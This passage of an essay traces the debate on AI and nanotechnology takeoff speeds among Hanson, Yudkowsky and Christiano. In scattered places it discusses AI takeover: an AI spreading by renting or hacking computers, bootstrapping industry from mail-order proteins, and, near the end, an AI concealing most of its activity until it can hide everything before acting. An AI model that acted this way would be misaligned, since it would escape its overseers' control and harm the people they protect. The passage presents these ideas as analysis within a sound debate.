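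In this example the machine's products would be cheap even if it ran far below capacity. If the household used it only 5 per cent of the time, its purchase price would add a dollar to each kilogram, which is trivial for a laptop but a lot for gravel. Even Freitas, one of the technology's strongest advocates, pictured a gradual spread to consumers, with nearly every household in a developed country acquiring a factory over twenty years.

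### What a lead is worth

Hanson made one exception to his case for gradual change. He wrote that self-reproduction could give the first company or military power to achieve it a "large and sudden, and hence destabilizing, cost advantage". The size of the advantage would depend on production costs just beforehand. Its suddenness would depend on the self-reproduction time, how far ahead the leader was, and whether anyone had designed products to exploit the lower cost. His draft had tied suddenness to reproduction time alone, and he added the other two factors before publication.

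Hanson lists these quantities without writing an equation. The simplest one for the leader's growth before the next group starts is:

growth during the lead = 2^(lead ÷ self-reproduction time)

| Self-reproduction time | Growth in a 30-day lead | Growth in a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about 1 billion times | about 10¹¹⁰ times |
| 7 days | about 20 times | about 5 × 10¹⁵ times |
| 30 days | 2 times | about 4,600 times |
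| 90 days | 1.26 times | about 17 times |
| 180 days | 1.12 times | about 4 times |

The formula makes the strong assumptions that inputs are free, that nothing else limits growth, and that rivals cannot copy the machine. A factor of 10¹¹⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, so some limit would stop the growth long before that point. Even with growth by a factor of a billion, the owner of a single ten-kilogram factory would end the month with more than ten million tonnes of factories, and would have to find over five million tonnes of material on the last day alone.

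If a rival starts thirty days later and grows at the same rate, the leader stays a billion times ahead as long as the assumptions hold. In practice the leader would reach a limit first, perhaps in energy or feedstock, and the rival would begin to catch up. Theft would help the rival even more, since stealing one working factory on the tenth day would cut the lead to ten days and the leader's advantage from a billion to about a thousand.

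The leader's advantage also depends on how much capacity rivals already have. If they have a million ordinary general plants, each as productive as the leader's first self-copying plant, the leader needs twenty doublings to match them. That takes twenty days at one day per copy, but almost ten years at 180 days per copy, and rivals can also build in that time. Hanson's point that ordinary plants might come first is therefore a strong objection only if the new plant copies itself slowly.

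The designs are harder to quantify. A group with a billion factories would not win a war if those factories could make only furniture. A group that saw the breakthrough coming could prepare weapon designs in advance, although its rivals could do the same.

The outcome depends on how long an assembler takes to reproduce itself, which nobody knows and which could be anything from Drexler's seventeen minutes to several years. Hanson does not rule out a sudden monopoly, but he identifies what someone predicting one would have to show.

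### Dreams of Autarky

Most predictions of a sudden monopoly also assume that its owner could do without everyone else. Hanson attacked this assumption in "Dreams of Autarky". He posted the first version to the Extropians' list on 9 September 1999, and the longer version is dated September 2001. Excerpts appeared again in 2008, during his debate with Yudkowsky about AI.

In the essay, Hanson suggests that futurists share a bias towards imagining something like a self-sufficient tribe, because human minds have not adjusted to specialisation and trade. Human cells make most of what they need, and for most of history small tribes did too. Modern people are rich because they instead buy goods made far away, from parts and materials that come from still other places. The gains from specialising far exceed the cost of transport.

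One of Hanson's examples is "genie nanotech", a factory the size of a refrigerator that turns a few standard chemicals into any consumer product, including another factory. Besides placing atoms precisely, the device would have to automate the entire manufacturing process, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors. He thought this would require artificial intelligence far beyond what existed at the time.

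Another example is the "local singularity", in which one small group repeatedly improves its own ability to make advances until it can take over the world. For this to happen, progress in the group's field would have to depend only on advances in that field, and the group would have to be able to keep making them by itself. Hanson knew of no technology like this. Chipmakers, for instance, can keep solving ever harder problems partly because the rest of the world grows richer and pays for the work. When regions were isolated from one another in the past, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

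The historical argument is stronger than the psychological one. An explanation of why people might believe in self-sufficient factories is not evidence that the factories won't work. Hanson more or less accepts this when he says that high levels of self-sufficiency are physically possible. He doubts that people would choose them, because small groups that trade are still far more capable than isolated ones, even though both are improving.

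David Blenkinsop replied the next day that none of this made a takeover impossible. He argued that someone a century earlier who predicted that armies would not adopt radio, because it might let one empire dominate and ruin the world's interdependence, would have been wrong. He also compared a technological takeover to a political coup, whose leader seizes the connections that control an army and does not need to live apart from the economy. He still thought a takeover was unlikely, because new technology advances by trial and error and early versions have faults.

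The comparison with a coup shows a gap in Hanson's argument. A group could buy materials, energy and ideas from everyone else while keeping its own best designs secret. A commenter made a similar point in 2008, using Google as the example of a company that takes from the world without sharing all of its work. A would-be monopolist doesn't have to be self-sufficient, as long as it can withstand being cut off until it has won.

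The size of the group was another point of dispute. In September 1999 a correspondent told Hanson that the smallest plausible candidate was a small country or a major corporation, and Hanson changed the essay to match. The correspondent also thought that even crude nanotechnology could conquer most countries by slipping past their security and setting off small explosions at chosen points. Hanson said this vastly underestimated the difficulty, but supported his claim only with a joke about a cartoon. In 2008 he noted that the Manhattan Project, probably the largest isolated research project in history, was still a small fraction of the world economy. A commenter replied that it had employed a large share of the world's best scientists in the relevant fields, which is surely the better measure of how far ahead a project might get.

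In the 2008 comments, Yudkowsky replied with the counterexample of computers. Specialised hardware can do many tasks much faster, and sending information costs almost nothing, yet an ordinary computer does most of its work on its own processor instead of sending it to specialised hardware elsewhere. He suggested that Hanson might expect factories to keep trading parts merely because they always had. Hanson answered that both computing and manufacturing were old enough to be well adapted to their circumstances, and that nobody knew which way those circumstances would change. Since then, a great deal of heavy computing has moved to distant data centres full of specialised chips, which weakens both Yudkowsky's example and Hanson's own use of the computer as the model for general plants.

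They disagreed less about automation. Yudkowsky argued that automating one step brings little benefit while people still do the others, because the line can't run at full speed until every step is automated. Automating the last remaining step would therefore be worth much more than automating the earlier ones. He added that molecular machines should be easier to automate, since they work in a closed space with very regular parts, and that the huge number of operations would make automation essential. But he found it "extremely plausible" that automation would increase over time, as it had in DNA sequencing, and that a fully automatic system would not appear all at once. Hanson agreed, and added that different groups might each automate one part of production and ship the results to each other.

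Yudkowsky had held a similar view years earlier. In a passage that Hanson quoted in July 2000, Yudkowsky suggested that engineers might at first have to assemble complicated objects under close supervision, at thousands or millions of dollars a gram, and that prices might then fall about tenfold a year. He called this much more gradual than a sudden drop to a dollar a kilogram. At a tenfold drop each year, prices would reach that level in six to nine years. This would give rivals and governments time to react, but it would still be extremely fast for an industrial revolution. Hanson noted that gradual arrival was already a popular position among the nanotechnology people at the National Science Foundation.

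### Who would own the factories

These arguments concern how gradual the change would be and whether one group could dominate the rest. Hanson was much less optimistic about a separate question, whether ordinary people would own the machines.

In September 1996 Dan Clemmensen argued on the list that molecular manufacturing would make local production cheaper than shipping goods from a central site, so anyone could drop out of the global economy. Hanson replied that physical production did not drive that economy, and that companies also spend money on inventing products, marketing them and retooling. Clemmensen then asked what could slow the technology down, since it would help people build better versions of it. Hanson answered that feedback implies change but not necessarily fast change, because designing and testing take time and the machines would be very complex.

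A few days later, in *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, Hanson (1996) listed the assumptions behind the argument. It assumes a device smaller than a house that can scan and copy any object, repair itself, and reproduce within a year from what is available on an acre of land. It also assumes that nobody strictly enforces copyright on the design and that the state protects land ownership cheaply. Nearly everyone with an acre could then have such a device within a hundred copying times. Hanson had little doubt that the device would eventually be possible. But he pointed out that designs might destroy themselves when someone tried to scan them, that free designs might be much worse than private ones, that taxes on the land might be heavy, and that many people might own no land. If the dream depends on eight such assumptions, each 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that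 all of them hold is about 17 per cent. The assumptions are not actually independent, since a world with weak copyright would probably also have better free designs.

Some list members remained more hopeful, and one replied to the 2003 draft that anyone content with free designs could live "for free", except when they needed medical care. The published paper allows for hobbyists and open-source designs, but predicts that the owners of the technical standards will hold a commanding position, as Intel and Microsoft then did in personal computers. Sellers might offer a few "lifestyle packages" that cost most of a customer's income and include the use of a wide range of designs, though this would require a lot of coordination among sellers and some way to stop customers from sharing. Much of the profit could therefore go to a few companies even if every home had its own factory.

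Freitas expected manufacturers to go further and bar household factories from making more factories, because a customer who can copy the product buys it only once. In his example, a machine that retails for $4,400 might cost $10 to make, and the maker keeps the difference only while customers can't copy it. Governments would also have reason to support such a ban, to control weapons and contraband.

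Hanson had already given a reason to doubt that a ban would hold. In January 2000 the writer Damien Broderick asked who would pay to develop a technology that undermines its own investors. Hanson replied that industry certainly would. De Beers might have suppressed a cheap way of turning oil into diamonds, because it dominated the diamond trade, but nobody dominates manufacturing as a whole. States could suppress a box that replaces most manufacturing only if they coordinated at least as closely as the nuclear powers have done to discourage proliferation. The same reasoning applies to Freitas's ban, because any one manufacturer could profit by breaking it. But if the ban did hold, consumers would get cheap goods while the manufacturers kept control of self-reproduction, which is what matters for a monopoly.

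### Other economists

The economic case against a sudden assembler breakthrough comes mostly from Hanson. The government volumes include a chapter by another economist, Irwin Feller, on how to analyse nanotechnology's effects on society, and the workshop had panels on productivity and future economic scenarios. The NSET Subcommittee, the federal body coordinating the field, sponsored the official report, *Nanotechnology: Societal Implications* (2005), but the report reached no view on the matter. According to the report, nobody knew how broadly people would share the benefits, or whether cumulative effects could lead to rapid change. Hanson's paper is four pages long, and he called it a very preliminary analysis.

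*Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner Than You Think*, a 2007 study by the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, wrongly predicted that molecular nanosystems, possibly including devices that move through the body repairing DNA, would arrive between 2015 and 2020. But it also predicted that daily life would change much more slowly than science, because companies need time to turn discoveries into products and people resist reorganising their work. Firms had taken more than a decade to get from replacing typewriters with computers to rearranging their supply chains around the internet. This is good evidence about how fast businesses and households would adopt a new kind of factory, but much weaker evidence about a government that builds the factories itself and uses them to make weapons.

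## Nanotechnology in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff

In November and December 2008, Hanson used his arguments about assemblers in a dispute with Yudkowsky about artificial intelligence. They argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

Yudkowsky held that an AI able to redesign itself could go from unimportant to unstoppable before anyone caught up. He called this "foom". Hanson usually restated it as a takeover within about a week, and asked why anyone should expect something so fast. Yudkowsky answered that his argument would hold just as well if foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years might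 be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

Hanson expected an upheaval too. Earlier in 2008 he had written IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which divides human history into eras of steady growth. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15. Each switch therefore multiplied the growth rate by somewhere between 60 and 250. Another switch of that size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which is faster than his own figures imply.)

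In the same article, Hanson argued that even radical nanotechnology could not cause such a switch, because, as he had argued in 1999, it would lower costs in only a small part of the economy. He thought machines that do people's work could cause a switch, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. So both men thought AI could speed up growth far more than anything in the industrial era. They disagreed mostly about whether one project could cause that speedup alone.

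Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses them to improve the tools again, and keeps the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build ever better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but a few years later it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson explained this by arguing that tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting", because an AI that rewrites its own code changes the system that does the inventing, while a mouse leaves its user's brain unchanged.

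### "Total Nano Domination"

Yudkowsky discussed nanotechnology in a post as a simpler and less worrying case than AI. He asked whether it would spread across many countries, as computing had, or let one group get ahead of the rest of the world.

Programmers use software to write better software, and engineers use computers to design better chips. Yet no company or country turned an early advantage in computing into lasting military supremacy. Yudkowsky attributed this partly to the supply chain. Douglas Engelbart had to buy chips from Intel and power from the electricity company, and he couldn't make either better or cheaper. A local cascade, in which a project's improvements lead to further improvements within that project, can include only the steps the project carries out itself.

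Yudkowsky borrowed a quantity from nuclear physics, k, for the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. If k is 1.2 for a whole industry, but half of the follow-up work happens at other firms, the industry's improvements keep multiplying, while a firm that cuts itself off from the others has a k of only 0.6. At that firm, one improvement leads to an average total of 2.5, counting the first, before the process dies out. Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart could have kept k above 1 even with his own chip factory and power station, because computers did not yet help enough with designing computers.

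The nearly self-sufficient factory Drexler imagined might be different, because the atoms around it would be "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts." Its owner could do most of the steps alone, and each improvement would feed back only into the owner's work.

After making the case for a runaway, Yudkowsky argued against it. Suppose a hundred groups are racing and one succeeds a week before the others. Yudkowsky, like Hanson, saw that the leader would also need designs for things worth making, such as weapons or surveillance devices. Unless those designs already existed, a week might be far too short, even though Freitas had calculated that some kinds of replicator could spread through the Earth in two days.

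He also argued that self-replication is a matter of degree. A machine might make 25 per cent of its own parts, then 50, then 90, then 99, and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. Its owner could then double the number of machines only as fast as chips arrived. Yudkowsky thought ordinary cells make self-replication look misleadingly easy, because evolution builds it into everything for reasons specific to evolution. He expected engineers to achieve it late. By the time one country had machines that copied themselves from raw surroundings, others would have machines that did so from prepared feedstock, and all of them would still have their nuclear missiles.

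Yudkowsky accepted a gradual path mainly because he thought design would be difficult. He considered Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* properly cautious, except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that parts would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers already control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of programmers to make those bits do anything useful.

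Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a sudden AI takeoff, still worried about the politics of nanotechnology. He wondered what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American intelligence reported that Russia would have self-replicating machines within a year. In a comment on a later post, though, he classed nanotechnology as a field in which sharing could stop a leader from pulling away, so he thought it quite possible that nobody would ever take over the world with an assembler. He thought AI, by contrast, contained "upward cliffs", discoveries that would give one party the option of taking over even if everyone had shared everything up to that day.

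### One day ahead

The same post describes a race to produce uploads, which nanotechnology makes far less stable. An upload, which Hanson calls an "em", is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. In this scenario, many countries already have mature nanotechnology, including extremely fast computers. One team gets uploads sane enough to do research a day before anyone else, while the other teams' uploads still suffer seizures and memory lapses.

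In Yudkowsky's example, the first uploads run at 10,000 times human speed. One hour gives them a little over a year to work on their own defects and raise their speed to 100,000 times human speed. The next hour gives them eleven years, after which they might run at a million times human speed. Even if they got no faster after that, the remaining 22 hours before the second team's uploads could start would give them about 2,500 years of thinking.

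In a second version, uploads everywhere already run at 10,000 times human speed when one state finds a way to make them 50 per cent faster, fifty minutes before its rivals do. In those fifty minutes, an ordinary upload experiences about a year and an improved one about a year and a half. Yudkowsky suggested that the improved uploads might use the extra half-year to find two more 50 per cent gains, which would bring them to about 3.4 times their original speed.

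Hanson asked Yudkowsky to confirm the assumptions behind the one-day example. Hanson took "full-scale nanotechnology" to mean local, fully automated production that loses little efficiency by making everything on site. Using cheap feedstock, the team would double its capacity in much less than a day. Within the day, it would have more uploads than all the other teams combined, after adjusting for how fast the uploads ran.

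Yudkowsky replied that the example did not depend on production. He said that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would be roughly enough, and that the team would already own them.

That answer avoids Hanson's doubts about self-sufficient factories, but if fast computers are already common, the leader's rivals have them too. The leader's only advantage is then its software, which is even easier to steal than a factory. Not all the research would run at computer speed, either. Uploads could test changes to their own code very quickly, but if they needed a new brain scan that took an hour, they would experience the wait as more than a year.

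Yudkowsky himself noted that the example also depends on fast computers. If uploads arrive while computers are still slow, the first ones might run at a hundredth of human speed, so a day's lead would give them about fourteen minutes of thought. Hanson agreed that the order of events matters. He replied that uploads would displace workers gradually if brain scanning and modelling were ready before computers became cheap enough. But if one group made the last modelling breakthrough when computers already cost far less than human wages, it "could gain enormous wealth". Hanson thus came close to conceding the example for the case where the hardware comes first.

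Hanson's remaining objection was to the talk of winning. He argued that people who believe a race is a fight to the finish stop trading and sharing, and so bring about the fight they feared. Yudkowsky thought that whether the winner takes all depends on the technology, whatever people say about it. He accepted that beliefs could change the outcome when a technology gives the leader a moderate advantage.

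Hanson returned to the subject of factories a few days later. Local plants save on transport, but in bulk processing, as a rough rule, a plant's output rises with its volume while its cost rises with its surface area. A plant with eight times the capacity costs only four times as much, which favours a few large plants over many small ones. He added that an AI would find it harder to build what it needed in secret if manufacturing was not local. Yudkowsky answered that a clever enough AI could order proteins by post and start from those. Hanson replied that this required a week-old AI to know how to turn a few mail-order proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world.

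### Why AI might cascade harder

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking AI more dangerous than nanotechnology in this respect was that the feedback would be tighter. A molecular factory can make another factory, but people still have to design it, whereas an AI that improves its own research methods becomes better at finding the next improvement.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with computers. If human engineers double the speed of computers every eighteen months, and then become programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and the infinite series of doublings fits into three years. He did not expect anything literally infinite, but he thought such a process would either fizzle out or explode, and that the steady growth people are used to would require an unlikely balance.

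The pace of progress depends on how much harder each step gets. If each doubling of computer speed takes twice as much research as the last, the engineers' own doubled speed offsets the extra work, and doublings keep coming every eighteen months. If each takes three times as much, the next two doublings take 27 and then about 40 months. Yudkowsky argued that evolution had improved brains all the way to the human level without slowing down, so designers were unlikely to hit sharply diminishing returns around that level.

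Hanson replied that dozens of factors usually reinforce one another, and that together they produce exponential growth, with only rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who models only two of them can derive an explosion. He wrote that a real explosion requires a feedback loop much stronger than everything that holds it back. This is a good answer to the claim that one project will outpace the rest of the world. It does less to rule out an explosion across the whole economy, because human labour is one of the main things that hold growth back, and Hanson expected machines to replace it.

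Another of Yudkowsky's reasons was unused hardware. He suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps even one from 1996, could run a roughly human-level mind if somebody knew how to write it. The first working AI could then spread at once to thousands of machines by renting or hacking them. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it improve itself only ten times as fast, that might be enough to turn a slow cascade of improvements into a runaway one. Hanson answered in 2011 that the advantages of silicon over brains are open to every AI team, so they would make all the teams faster without putting one ahead.

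The gap between teams would have to come from insight, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most on this point. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, meaning the basic design of a mind, and that architecture depended mostly on deep insights. His favourite evidence was the chimpanzee, which has a quarter of a human's brain volume and 95 per cent of the DNA. Since four chimpanzees together cannot do the work of one scientist, he argued, a fairly small change in design must have had enormous effects.

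Hanson attributed the same facts to culture. Language and free hands let people pass on what they learned, and culture becomes very useful once enough of it accumulates, but is of little use before then. In his account, chimpanzees fell behind because they could not copy one another. The difference lies in how well discoveries spread, which requires no great improvement in the brain's design.

Hanson also calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply its ability by about a million. But he estimated that an AI would need to improve by over twenty orders of magnitude to go from less than one person's ability to more than the whole world's. To do that in a week, it would have to double its ability about every two and a half hours. Research on innovation suggested to him that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and he saw no sign that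 AI was about to have a long series of great ones.

Yudkowsky thought the figure misdescribed his view. He imagined that humans would work for some years to bring the AI to a critical point. In the second stage, which now included the assembler breakthrough, the AI would improve by two to six orders of magnitude until it had nanotechnology. It would then improve by further orders of magnitude. If Hanson's total was about right, most of the growth would come after the AI had built something like an assembler.

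He expected little trade between AIs, either. If two programs with different designs both learn to recognise an apple, he wrote, each stores what it learned in a form the other can't read. In 2008, AI developers couldn't buy ready-made knowledge for their programs, so each program started from raw data. Improvements would stay where they were made, and a local cascade depends on this.

Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few standards. He argued that academic researchers had little reason to make their programs compatible, but companies with customers would have reason to. He wrote that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share enough to build on one another's work. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a database, and thought serious AI projects might want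 to import its contents.

These arguments rested on a disagreement about precedents. Hanson compared AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He noted that the gains had spread more widely each time, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky preferred the origin of life, whose first successful replicator left no surviving rivals, and the origin of human intelligence. By 2013 Hanson was calling his three cases "a useful, if weak" guide. They are weak because, with so few cases, the choice of which to include nearly determines the conclusion.

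Yudkowsky also argued that, even if Hanson was right about trade, AIs might share all their improvements with one another but have no way to install them in human brains. People would then be like a country in which nobody can invest. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would be reluctant to endanger those rights by robbing humans. Whether or not that is true, a takeoff spread over thousands of AIs could still leave people with very little.

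### The record since 2008

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. The audience voted 45 to 40 for the motion before the debate and 33 to 32 against it afterwards, with 20 fewer people taking a side. Hanson won, but remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

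The development of AI since then is better evidence, though it is mixed. In 2008 Yudkowsky told a story in which someone asks whether he uses neural networks, and he answers, "I think emphatically not." He objected that people who used them were trying to build intelligence without understanding it. All the leading AI systems are now based on neural networks, and their developers still understand only part of how these systems work.

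Hanson gave the better description of how progress would come. In 2011 he wrote that most successes in AI arrive when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had largely the same design as GPT-2 from the year before but more than a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Insight also mattered, since both models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that was a real advance over earlier designs. But Google published the design, and other developers adopted it.

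The success of scale supports some of Yudkowsky's claims as well as Hanson's. Yudkowsky argued that enlarging one mind is different from adding more minds, and large networks can do things that no group of small ones has done. He also argued that nobody would get human-level performance in a field such as biological research without a mind that could learn many other jobs. The leading models are indeed general, and a single one can write programs, translate and answer legal questions.

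Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about where an AI's knowledge would come from. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Developers have come a long way by feeding enormous amounts of text into a fairly simple one, and the hand-typed facts in Cyc played no important part. But Hanson had also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and today's models do so by training on that text. They train on far more of it than anyone could read in a lifetime, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person does.

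Hanson's other major prediction has fared badly. In IEEE Spectrum, he guessed that the best chance of achieving human-level machine intelligence within a century was to copy the brain without understanding it. Nobody has yet uploaded a person, and AI has matched or surpassed human performance on many tasks without copying the brain.

Yudkowsky's predictions about trade have proved the least accurate. Developers now routinely adapt models that others have trained, which is very close to buying ready-made knowledge. They also train one model on another's answers, which works even when the two have different internal designs. Companies have become more secretive about their methods since about 2023, but employees who move between them take ideas with them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. About four months later the Chinese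 company DeepSeek released a comparable model, along with its weights and an account of the method. At the end of 2026 several companies still have models of similar ability.

Yudkowsky had written down in advance what would count against him. He thought it possible but unlikely that programmers with only partial insight would build a mind that was good at many tasks but poor at redesigning itself. Such a mind might improve smoothly up to average human ability, pushed along by its makers and already using huge amounts of hardware. He said this outcome would count against him "to some degree", and it is a fair description of the past several years. His analysis ruled out a further outcome, in which programmers pushed such a mind past the level of a very clever human and it still went on improving smoothly, without an intelligence explosion.

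Neither man has conceded. In October 2017 Yudkowsky claimed support from AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned Go from scratch and within days surpassed the versions that had beaten the best human players. It played better without the centuries of human knowledge about the game, and it had improved very quickly without redesigning itself. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, and that one more did not mean human-level AI was close. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that AI had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the position he had defended against Hanson implied, and he took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than that position.

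Yudkowsky is right about the speed of progress. But the motion at the Jane Street debate was about how much of the world the first mover would control, and on that question the record so far favours Hanson, who predicted fast progress by several companies at once.

However, this record covers AI that people improve, and the dispute was about AI that improves itself. AI systems have begun to do some AI research, though people still direct much of it. If ability doubles once a year, a company that is four months ahead has an advantage of about 26 per cent. If it doubled every week, the same lead would be a factor of more than 100,000. Rivals have kept up partly by hiring one another's staff and reading one another's papers, and neither gets faster just because the research does. They might still keep up if their own AIs could work out what the leader had done, or if somebody stole the leader's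 model.

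## Paul Christiano's argument for a continuous takeoff

Hanson's case for a gradual takeoff relied heavily on trade between specialists. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made a case that doesn't depend on trade. Scott Alexander presents Christiano as Hanson's successor in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, but Christiano was less committed to a gradual takeoff than that suggests. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

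### What "slow" means

Christiano called his scenario a slow takeoff and defined it by world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In a slow takeoff, output finishes doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. He also expected an eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling.

World output now doubles in about 25 years, according to Alexander, which is growth of a little under 3 per cent a year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. So even the "slow" stage, the four-year doubling, would bring as much growth in two years as the world now gets in twelve.

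World output is easy to define, but *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve smoothly and still fail this test. Suppose that AI accounts for 1 per cent of output and its output quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent a year. If total output starts at 100, it reaches 106 after one year, 121 after two, 172 after three and 367 after four. Total output more than doubles in the fourth year, but it grows only from 96 to 172 in the four years before that. No four-year doubling comes first, even though AI output grows at a constant rate.

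Another objection is that an AI might become able to take over before economic growth speeds up at all, in which case people watching growth figures would have no warning. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought GDP was overrated as a measure for this reason.

### Why a worse version should come first

A worse version of a thing is usually easier to build, so Christiano argues that before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, someone should be able to build one that is slightly less capable.

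He then argues that the slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. A system that did scientific research nearly as well as the best possible one would still transform industry and give its owner a large military advantage.

The argument also depends on people building the worse version when they can. Christiano expects them to because many people will be trying, with a lot of money. If a company could raise enough to train an AI able to take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that would merely transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. If a company waited to build the full version, its rivals' weaker systems would already have changed the world by the time it finished.

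If all of this is right, growth passes through 10 and 30 per cent a year before reaching anything higher, and the leader's rivals have systems almost as good as its own. But the conclusion depends on every step. If the slightly worse version is useless, nobody gets any warning from it. If it would be useful but nobody builds it, a latecomer can overtake everyone in one jump.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. Before AI is great at self-improvement, he wrote, it will be mediocre at it. If one system could achieve runaway self-improvement in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and would therefore have done it first. He imagined AI doubling the productivity of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again in perhaps six months, and again in three. This progress would be extremely fast, but each step would build on the one before.

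### Thresholds

Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano in an online chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) give the full transcript.

Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors, but denied that their effects are proportional to how close they come to the final invention. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers' earlier machines didn't fly, even slowly. On this view, anyone can look back and find a smooth curve leading up to a catastrophe, but nobody could have used it as a warning beforehand.

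Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a chain reaction, as he had against Hanson, to argue that a tiny change in the design produces an enormous change in behaviour. The process dies out if each improvement sets off an average of 0.999 further improvements, but grows without limit if the average is 1.001.

How suddenly that change arrives, however, depends on how long each round of improvement takes. At 1.001, the process needs about 693 rounds to double, which takes less than a thousandth of a second if each round lasts a microsecond and almost two years if each lasts a day. A bomb's chain reaction is sudden because neutrons are fast, so the threshold alone does not make a sudden takeoff likely. Yudkowsky also has to show that an AI would complete its rounds quickly from the start.

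Alexander doubted that the comparison with a reactor fits, because AI research has no equivalent of escaping neutrons. Human researchers already keep improving AI without becoming smarter themselves, so in a sense the process has been above the threshold for decades. Christiano similarly argued that AI will overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. He saw no reason to expect this to happen only once AI can double its ability in ten seconds. This is a good answer if people and AI contribute to the same process, but a weaker one if some ability is worth nothing until an AI can do a whole job without help.

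### Missing ingredients

Yudkowsky's main example of such an ability was again the difference between chimpanzees and people. Hanson had attributed this difference to culture, while Christiano attributed it to what evolution was selecting for. Christiano argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology partly because being good at it did little to help them survive, so evolution could leave easy improvements unmade for millions of years. AI companies want their products to be useful, so they will make such improvements as soon as they find them.

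Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still produced general intelligence with a fairly small change to an ape's brain, and without selecting for it. He concluded that some designs turn a small change into a very wide range of abilities, and that AI developers might find one. He granted that training networks on huge amounts of data had opened another path, with broad but shallow abilities, and that progress along it might be smoother. But he saw no reason to assume that this path would transform the economy before developers found the deeper kind of ability.

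Christiano's explanation greatly weakens the chimpanzee example but does not show that no missing ingredient exists. A smooth path might also be short. Alexander compared the seven million years between chimpanzees and people with some 500 million years of animal evolution, then applied the same ratio to AI research since 1955 and got about one year. The comparison is forced, as he acknowledged, but a year between a system like a chimpanzee and one like a person would be too short for a four-year doubling.

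Much of the chat was about how investment affects sudden progress. Christiano attributed the sudden success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, to the move from lone programmers to a large laboratory. He expected such jumps to become rare once an industry had spent hundreds of billions of dollars and taken the easy gains. Yudkowsky answered that a well-funded field can still neglect the approach that matters. People spent fortunes on ships and railways while the Wright brothers, two bicycle makers, worked on flight, and nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He thought a huge AI industry might similarly leave an unusual prototype to a single team.

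This was Yudkowsky's best argument, because it challenges the step that the rest of Christiano's argument depends on. For Christiano to be right, there must be plenty of money and it must be spent on the right approach.

### Regulation and concealment

Yudkowsky also thought that governments would prevent AI from noticeably raising economic growth. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but approval took years, so designing one in an hour would change little. He expected output to grow by about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips leave plenty of room for growth, and that at least some countries would allow it.

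An AI might also hold itself back. In Yudkowsky's example, a system that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. A small gain in its ability to hide would then cause a large change in its behaviour.

Both arguments give reasons why smooth progress in what AI can do might not show up in output, or in anything else that people watch. Neither is much of an argument against smooth progress itself. They also made the dispute very hard to test, because both men predicted fairly ordinary trends for the next few years. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming surprises as victories without naming any in advance.

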